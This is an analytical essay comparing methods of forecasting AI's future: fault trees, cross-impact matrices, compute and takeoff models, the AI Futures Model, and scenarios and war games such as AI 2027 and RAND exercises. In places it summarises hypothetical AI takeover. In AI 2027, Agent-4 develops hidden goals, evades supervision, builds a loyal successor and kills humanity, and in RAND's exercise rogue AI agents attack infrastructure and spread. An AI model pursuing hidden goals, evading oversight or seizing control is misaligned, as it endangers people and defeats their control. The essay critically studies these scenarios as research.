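The choice between an OR gate and an AND gate can matter even more. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but later say that the AI gains its decisive advantage if it improves itself *and* nobody contains it. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the probability would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second makes more sense, because an AI that never improves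 itself leaves no superintelligence to contain.

The model also includes five measures that could reduce the risk, one of which is human enhancement. Barrett and Baum expect enhancement to help mainly if AI improves slowly enough for enhanced people to keep up. They warn that enhanced people might build unsafe AI, or that enhancement might arrive too late. Their diagrams link enhancement to slow self-improvement but not to the creation of AI, though they call these links illustrative. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees may be too simple on their own for risks in which technology, economics and politics interact. A fault tree runs in one direction, so it cannot show feedback, which modellers usually express in equations.

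### Too many questions, uncertain answers and missing combinations

A matrix of *n* events requires *n*² − *n* conditional probabilities, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for 40. The 1964 panel on scientific breakthroughs produced 49 items, which would have required 2,352. Gordon pointed out that experts may well tire before they finish. Analysts can divide the matrix among specialists, split the drivers into linked groups, or skip pairs that look unrelated. Skipping pairs saves the most work, but it may remove the unexpected links the method is meant to reveal.

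It is also unclear whether the extra work produces better forecasts. Gordon conceded in 1994 that nobody had proved conditional probabilities to be more accurate than simple ones, and almost 30 years later Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. They suggest that it might improve forecasts by making them consistent and by forcing experts to consider how events affect one another. But the four figures in the implant example (50%, 40%, 80% and 30%) are consistent, and all of them could still be wrong. Gordon's better defence of the method is that an analyst can change one doubtful judgement and run the matrix again to see whether that judgement deserves more of the experts' time.

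Cross-impact balances don't require experts to give probabilities, but because the scores are added together, several mild encouragements can outweigh one serious obstacle. If an implant cannot work without a certain material, for example, no amount of investment or public enthusiasm should make up for its absence. The analyst can give the missing material a very large negative score, but only if they notice the problem.

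Simulations can also miss rare disasters. A combination with a one in 100,000 chance probably won't appear in 10,000 runs, which Koessler and Schuett see as a drawback for companies that want to study catastrophes. Fault trees avoid this problem by starting from the catastrophe.

Judging events in pairs can miss an effect that depends on three. Suppose memory implants will spread only if the two leading manufacturers choose the same technical standard, and each is equally likely to choose either of two. Knowing one manufacturer's choice leaves the implants' chances at 50%, so the matrix would show no influence from either company, even though knowing both choices would settle whether the implants spread. Gordon recognised that such effects may be important but thought that including them all would make the questionnaires far too long. Asking how every pair of events affects every other event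 would add 360 judgements for a list of ten and 29,640 for a list of 40. Adding "both manufacturers choose the same standard" to the list as a separate event would require fewer judgements, but only works if someone has thought of it.

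## Deriving scenarios from trends and equations

Feedback is hard to follow in prose. Suppose AI helps researchers build better AI, so that each doubling of its ability takes a fifth less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.6 and the third about 7.7, and an endless series of doublings takes only 60 months in total. In the model, ability becomes infinite within five years, though a shortage of chips or electricity would stop the growth first. If each doubling instead takes a fifth longer than the last, fewer than four fit into the same five years. A novelist could make either future sound natural, but a modeller has to state the number that separates them, and a reader who doubts that number can change it and run the model again.

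Modellers also like to start from measurable quantities, such as spending on chips, because later measurements can show that an input was wrong. Sarma and colleagues accept that some of these inputs have predictive value. For example, trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and AI has improved fairly regularly as developers used more computing power to train it.

### Kurzweil, Cotra and Davidson

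The simplest models extend a past trend into the future. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over about a century, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. He extended the curve past an estimate of the brain's computing power and predicted human-level machines by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045. A curve like this shows when people could afford the hardware, but not whether they would have the software to make it intelligent.

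In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Cotra put the brain at roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person might need 10²⁴ calculations. If developers had to repeat the work of evolution, they might need 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted these and several intermediate estimates, projected when someone could afford each, and reached a median date of about 2050. The highest estimate was 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the median depended at least as much on the weights as on the measurements.

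Cotra treated better software as a steady trend. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI changes that trend by automating a growing share of research and of the wider economy. His central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a version of the model programmed by the research organisation Epoch AI, lets readers enter their own parameters.

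*GATE* (2025) develops the economic side of Davidson's work. Its three modules link investment to computing power, computing power to automation, and automation to economic output, which pays for more investment. The model assumes a benevolent planner who maximises the value of everyone's consumption over time, but companies racing one another may invest quite differently.

### The loop in the AI Futures Model

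The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, concentrates on research inside the leading AI company. Its earlier models supported the story *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, the new model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point. It works as a loop:

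1. The modellers forecast the company's human workforce and its computing power for experiments and for training.
2. People and AI agents together supply coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more capable.
3. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. Extra programmers can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power.
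4. "Research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one. AI's taste improves with its capability.
5. These lessons make the software more efficient. The modellers multiply efficiency by training computation to get "effective compute", their measure of capability. If a better method needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles.
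6. More capable AI codes and does research better, and the loop returns to the second step.

The modellers read off the dates when AI passes certain milestones. An "automated coder" exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence. Each date marks when a capability first exists, not when it is widely used.

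### Setting the threshold by task length

The forecast date for an automated coder depends on how capable AI must be to replace programmers. The modellers first set this threshold using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one, at 80% success, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland shortened the doubling time to 4.5 months, and Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

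From April's best result of about 1.5 hours at 80% success, AI needs 10.4 more doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At the measured pace of four months each, that would take until roughly autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date therefore relied heavily on doublings getting faster, and forecasters disagree about whether they will.

The measured trend also depends on its start date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At those rates, 10.4 doublings would take 3.8 to 6 years.

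By then the measurements were becoming less reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that the best system would reach a 24-hour time horizon at 50% success by the end of the year. Within weeks METR, where Cotra now works, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The test had so few tasks hard enough for the new model that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

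### The simple version, worked through

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made coding uplift their preferred measure in August. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives engineers no help, so the useful part is uplift minus one. Their simple model assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. If *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at which AI can replace the coders, and *D* the doubling time, the wait is:

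*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x today and 20x for the automated coder, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, until May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Uplift today | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Automated coder |
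|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, so the vagueness of the milestone makes little difference. Present uplift matters more, and nobody has measured it well. The 1.04x figure is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x range found in a METR study. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from an April survey of Anthropic's own staff.

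The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. They argue that exaggeration by staff would affect the rate only if it was growing. But the 1.25x figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4x figure was a geometric mean, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower, and this deference moved the answer by six months.

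### From parameter values to scenarios

In the full model, each forecaster gives a range for each parameter instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from every range, follows the loop forward and repeats the process many times. Each run is a possible history with its own dates. In August the three forecasters, after adjusting the results by judgement, gave these dates for the automated coder:

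| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates are fairly close at the early end but differ by 40 years at the late end. A planner who used only the medians would miss the scenarios in which humans keep doing some of the coding for decades.

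Two runs can also diverge after the automated coder arrives on the same date, say 2028. In one, AI's research taste improves quickly as effective compute grows, and the company has plenty of computing power for experiments. Superintelligence might follow within a year, before a legislature could pass a law. In the other, taste improves slowly and experiments have to wait for chips, so superintelligence takes more than six years. Governments would then have time to see how automated coding affects employment and security. A scenario writer could turn each run into a story and know exactly which assumptions separate them.

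The assumptions behind these runs are very uncertain. The modellers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is from 2 to about 200 times. They also correct for things the equations omit. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland allowed extra time for unknown errors. He had done the same with an earlier model and later judged that earlier adjustment to have been right.

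### Three anchors with the same authors

The August update kept time horizons and added two other ways of setting the threshold, uplift and revenue. For uplift, the modellers enter today's uplift and its current doubling time, and the full model calculates how capable an automated coder must be. For revenue, they relate the leading company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability and guess what that revenue would be when an automated coder first exists. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow, and used a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year.

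They run the model separately with each anchor and combine the results as a weighted mixture. This keeps the spread of dates from all three, which an average of the medians would hide. In Kokotajlo's forecast, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who quoted the model's website, uplift had a weight of about 50% and a median of October 2027. That is seven months before the simple version's date, mainly because the full model includes the feedback from AI to research.

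Readers complained most about revenue. One pointed out that a company can sell more AI without getting much closer to a system that works without human coders. Another noted that competition can hold revenue down while capability rises. The modellers acknowledge that profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers also affect revenue, but they allow for these factors only by intuition.

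All three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they would imply, and he became slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose inputs for uplift.

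Careful blinding could not have made the anchors independent, because the same three people set the inputs and all the anchors feed into one model, with the same forecasts of computing power and equations for research. If the supply of chips fell short, all three dates would move together. Sarma and colleagues think agreement across independent methods strengthens a forecast, but they also want outsiders to test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events, as happens in climate modelling. The project lets anyone change the inputs online, which makes its assumptions easier to test.

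### The November revision

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the model. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

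The modellers responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, though one based on reported uplift gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect such a researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

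Filtering the runs is a sound way to learn from evidence if the equations are right. But when over 96% of runs fail to match the present, there is reason to doubt the equations, and the surviving runs still use them. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The three anchors' agreement in August had not revealed a problem, because all three relied on a model that underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

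In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the revision went too far. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of up to 12x in October. Tadepalli calculates that even 7x would mean the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and doubts that the researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3x. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the OpenAI figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, if both figures are treated as coding uplift in October, the simple model gives February 2027 for 12x and April 2029 for 1.3x.

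Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to do this when its researchers become more productive. Doubling that computing power relative to its trend would by itself speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. If Anthropic did provide more, METR's guess of 80% overstates AI's contribution.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than expected. The evidence on the second is weaker. Labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without computing power becoming a bottleneck, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts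 that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third link instead. This argument does not fully apply to Tadepalli's explanation, because extra computing power bought with investors' money comes from outside the loop.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Mowshowitz notes that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

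### Where a trend might break

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove a trend will keep driving it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that AI speeding up programmers is not evidence that it can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup shows how close it is to doing all of it.

If AI did 95% of coding tasks instantly and people did the other 5% at their old pace, a project would take a twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20x. Yet a company that had fired its programmers could not finish anything. The modellers avoid this outcome by assuming that the share of tasks AI can do eventually reaches 100%. They find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding task. They may well be right, but we cannot tell from the measured uplift when AI will be able to do the last few per cent of tasks.

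A similar gap separates a superhuman AI researcher from an AI that outdoes experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress usually see the obstacle in this gap, for instance because data on work outside AI research is hard to collect. METR's findings about Anthropic are not evidence about that obstacle. In August, Lifland had already named data as a possible bottleneck and lengthened the forecast slightly to allow for it.

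Political decisions could also slow the trend, and Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause. Since August the project has stated that its dates are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier published notes implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although the forecasters had given this little thought and some had assumed the opposite. The clarification makes the forecasts harder to check, because if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the equations may have been wrong or somebody may have slowed development.

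## Following one path step by step, in writing or in play

The AI Futures Model can estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but its equations do not cover whether the company that built it would tell the president, or what the president would do in response. Either decision could speed up the next step or prevent it. Some futurists study such decisions by following a single path in detail. An author can invent each decision, or players in a game can make it.

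### The case for concreteness

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, when he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He thought most serious discussion of AI's future was too abstract. People debated whether AI would accelerate economic growth, or whether one project or several would lead, without describing what any particular year would be like.

Writing a detailed account forces the author to settle questions that a vague one leaves open. "Governments will regulate AI propaganda" sounds reasonable but doesn't specify which governments, which companies or which kinds of propaganda. In Kokotajlo's version of 2026, the rules are a patchwork. They might cover Facebook but not the *New York Times*, or advertisers but not political campaigns, and officials often enforce them poorly.

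Kokotajlo also objected that most authors choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it. He wanted to work forwards in time, asking at each point what would really happen next. Working this way, he realized how little he knew. At several points he kept an event that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better.

Later readers can also check the details of a scenario, such as Kokotajlo's figure of about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations for the largest training run up to 2024. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and he asked anyone who held this against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare storytellers, but a planner might still have done better with a few broad forecasts that turned out to be right.

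### Five years, one at a time

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that each year was his best guess at a plausible continuation, and that he had not been confident of every event. The main thread runs as follows:

- **2022:** Companies train large models on images as well as text. Their chatbots are fun but erratic.
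- **2023:** The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips, so it is hard to build bigger ones.
- **2024:** Companies therefore refine the models they have. The hype fades, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs.
- **2025:** Researchers build a large model into a bigger system and train the whole system to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts.
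- **2026:** The same techniques produce AI assistants that do useful economic work. Investment surges and chips run short again.

The assistants of 2026 depend on the Diplomacy system of 2025, which depends on the large models of 2023. A second storyline, about propaganda, is mostly separate. In it, AI makes persuasion easier, the internet splits into four territories, each with its own censorship, and politicians shaped by this environment can no longer act. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges that the rise in AI propaganda did not happen, but a reader can remove that storyline, including the political paralysis, and still keep the assistants.

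Kokotajlo took some of his numbers from Cotra's forecasting model. He assumed that by 2025 better methods would cut the computation needed for a given AI system to a tenth of its 2020 level, and that the price of computation would also fall to a tenth. Training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would then cost ten million. A written path can include the results of equations, but its author still has to decide what people do with the cheaper computation.

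He had planned to continue the story until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but he published only the part up to 2026 so that readers' comments could help him write the rest.

### How five authors wrote *AI 2027*

The longer story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. Kokotajlo and three other researchers supplied the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation around a table.

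The authors wrote the first version without aiming for a particular ending, and it ended in disaster. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second ending, which branches off from roughly the same premises and went through several drafts. They say that their goal was accuracy and that they recommend neither ending. But they knew what kind of result they wanted from the second, which makes it closer to the backward writing that Kokotajlo had criticised, so readers have more reason to treat the first as a forecast.

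A scenario that follows a single path also needs a single date for AGI. AI 2027 has AGI arriving in 2027, the year its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later. This is possible because even the most likely year can have a low probability. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less thinks AGI will probably not arrive in 2027. A planner who took 2027 as the authors' central estimate would have expected AGI sooner than the authors did.

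The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The table sets out its main steps.

| Date in the story | What happens | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds enormous data centres for Agent-1, a model that uses 200 times as much training computation as GPT-4. | Investors keep paying for chips. |
| 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's research. | The company uses its best model on its own work. |
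| Early 2027 | China steals the next model, Agent-2. | China lacks chips and has fallen behind, and OpenBrain's security cannot stop a determined state. |
| Spring 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers. | Agent-2 has helped to find better training methods. |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms human AI researchers and has goals of its own. | Copies of Agent-3 do much of the research, and people struggle to supervise it. |
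| October 2027 | A leak reveals the danger, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. | Safety researchers have found evidence against Agent-4, and China is close behind. |

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The government gives the successor more and more power to stay ahead of China, and in 2030 AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and researchers build models whose reasoning people can follow. A small group of people keeps control of superintelligence.

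Setting out the steps like this shows where a reader can disagree. Without the theft, China would be further behind, and the committee could pause at less risk. But Chinese companies might still catch up on their own, and the pressure could return. The step to Agent-4's hidden goals is harder to replace. Faster research explains why people have too little time to check Agent-4, but not why its goals would be bad. The story needs a separate theory of what training does to an AI's goals, which is discussed in a supplement. A reader who rejects that theory could accept everything up to the summer of 2027 and then write a third ending, in which OpenBrain's leaders gain enormous power from an obedient machine.

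Every added step makes the whole path less likely, but it also helps critics identify what they dispute. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

### *AI 2040* and the question of backcasting

Several of the same authors published a very different story in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes "Plan A", their proposal for avoiding both earlier endings. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence, with computing power as the target.

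The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they do predict what would happen if governments did. They wrote a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail what they call "scenario scrutiny". When someone tries to describe in detail how a proposal succeeds, it often turns out to be less likely to work, or to have worse side effects, than its supporters had admitted.

*AI 2040* is therefore only partly backcasting. Its authors chose policies to reach a future they wanted, in which humanity avoids catastrophe and flourishes, but once the deal is in place, they reason forwards about what it would cause. Shell's planners fixed the climate target in "Horizon" in advance, whereas scenario scrutiny is supposed to be able to turn up evidence against the plan.

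That test is weaker than it could be because the authors also decided that the plan would succeed, "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". They discuss secret AI projects and the possible decline of the deal in supplements. A full backcast would also have to explain why Washington and Beijing sign in 2029, a step the authors recommend but do not expect. If 2029 passes without a deal, their predictions about the deal's effects will remain untested.

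### Letting players make the choices

Someone writing a single path has to decide what every side does. The person who writes the American president's offer also writes the Chinese reply, which may be more predictable than a real opponent's. Avin notes that single experts tend to predict badly, partly because they have a limited perspective and miss hidden feedback. In a role-playing game, other people make the opposing moves.

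*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) combines two earlier lists of conditions that suit role play. The outcome depends on several parties' decisions, the possible choices are unclear, large organisations may have to work together, and forecasters expect big changes and conflict. A race to build advanced AI meets all of these conditions.

They also cite evidence that role-play can improve forecasts. Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong found that both experts and novices were very poor at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in another person's place. When people took the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. But those tests concerned particular decisions, so they give little support to a game that must also simulate a decade of technology.

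### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as an informal exercise. Over two years its designers ran more than 30 events with three to 70 participants, who could take any role and any action. Players were supposed to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

Avin and colleagues then designed a more structured version with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. In later versions, people usually played in teams of two or three. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the rules. Each turn covers about two years and goes like this:

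1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and decides how to use its researchers. It can keep either decision secret, and no team knows what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator works out all the results together, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Dice settle many of the uncertain ones.
4. The facilitator describes how the world has changed, and the next turn begins.

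Suppose Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids developing more capable AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly keeps developing it. In the same turn, China sends hackers to copy Microsoft's work. If the dice roll goes China's way, China gets the technology and learns that Microsoft broke the treaty. Neither team planned that combination, and a lone author might not have thought of it.

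Technological progress follows a "technology tree", in which players need earlier advances before they can attempt later ones. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for every unit of talent it assigned to a project. The online version reduced the tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has several levels, and the fourth leads to transformative AI, whose impact would be on the scale of the industrial revolution. A team that deploys such a system usually has to roll dice to find out whether the system is safe.

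### What the designers learned from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams stole AI secrets in every game, often late enough to ruin a rival that had neglected security. In quite a few games, the second-place team attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop such AI jointly, and these often failed because someone defected. The games that went well almost always involved cooperation, especially early cooperation with ways to verify compliance.

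Most strikingly, no team with transformative AI ever delayed deploying it because of an imminent danger, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. The rules did not force teams to go ahead, so this result is better evidence about behaviour than most of the other patterns. But players knew that the game was about to end and that they could lose by waiting. A real company would not know when the competition would end, and would have to live with the consequences of its decision.

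The games are weaker evidence about China. Players on the Chinese team tended to take safety seriously and act consistently, while American elections disrupted earlier agreements. Partly because of such games, the facilitators became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. Yet 34 of the 35 games with a physical location took place in Europe or the United States, and the other took place in Singapore. The designers acknowledge that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The facilitators may have changed their minds about China largely because of how Europeans and Americans imagine it.

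The designers made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, partly to surprise players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. By 2024 they found the game's pace closer to reality than their forecasts had been.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Intelligence Rising covers the race towards transformative AI, while RAND's exercises begin with a crisis. RAND had earlier used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) adapted the format because they expect much of US policy on AGI to develop in response to crises. They report four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency".

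Each run lasts two hours, involves 10 to 16 people and requires no preparation. The participants play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories. Participants decide again and then reconsider their first decision. Some groups also backcast, asking what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

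The groups' answers depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading |

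If a government prepared to fight China in the first week, it would have trouble asking China for help in the second. Participants therefore wanted a faster way to identify the source of an attack. They also wanted measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They doubted that the government could shut down only the affected machines, or that it knew which ones to disconnect first.

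RAND wrote both turns in advance, so a group's decision in the first turn doesn't affect what happens in the second. This makes the runs easier to compare, because every group faces the same crisis. But unlike players of Intelligence Rising, participants don't find out what their choices would have caused. If a group recommended military action against China, for instance, it wouldn't learn how China would respond.

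Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in the *Infinite Potential* series, report six runs of the exercise "Two Moonshots". American intelligence agencies first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants made opposite recommendations from the same facts, which suggests that an author who presents either response as the natural one would be hiding a dispute.

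### Whose assumptions, whose rules and how many runs

Both written paths and games depend on the people who make them. The comments and exercises behind *AI 2027* could correct many mistakes, but the same few authors decided which corrections to accept. Three men helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games and helped write the article about them. They completed the documentation form for only 17 games, and their impressions were not independent because they regularly exchanged experiences. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former government officials.

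More runs by the same team do not solve this problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want teams in other parts of the world to develop their own games and compare results. The prizes for alternatives to *AI 2027* serve a similar purpose. If teams with different assumptions still find that countries in second place attack the leader, the finding will deserve more confidence.

A facilitator's rules can also produce a lesson that seems to come from the players. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often deploy transformative AI on the last turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team but about 34% with three (0.7³). If the rules instead allowed one safe system to restrain the unsafe ones, three teams would have about a 97% chance of a good ending (1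 − 0.3³). The first rule makes a race look much more dangerous than the second, even if the players behave identically.

Other lessons also partly reflect the game's rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so governments, unsurprisingly, usually fell behind. American teams had to pass extra checks to nationalise a company, and they nationalised companies less often than Chinese teams did.

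The designers' main safeguard is a discussion after each game, in which the facilitator reveals what was secret and players record any disagreement with the rulings. Some war games go further and have separate referees make the rulings. Publishing the rules also helps, because another team could replay the ending with a different safety roll. These measures let people see how much depends on a rule, though they don't make the rule true.

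A single run, like a single story, shows at most that something could happen. Repeating it adds only limited evidence. If the 43 games were independent samples, the absence of any team that delayed deployment would suggest that a team would delay in fewer than about 7% of similar games. That figure would apply to people playing this game under these rules, not to real companies. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 participants, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. Repeated runs like these can show how often officials and experts ask for a particular capability, but not how often the crisis will occur.

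Girven, who worked on the virus exercises, replies that their goal is preparedness, not prediction. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument from military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for.

This is a good defence of the Robot Insurgency exercise. One run is enough to show that officials have no plan for shutting down infected machines, and such a plan would also help against human hackers. The defence is weaker when preparations conflict. A government might build closer links with China's cyber agencies if it expected a rogue AI, but would keep its distance if it expected a Chinese attack. To choose, officials need some idea of which danger is more likely, which they can't get by running either scenario more times.

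## Whether human enhancement belongs in the same scenario

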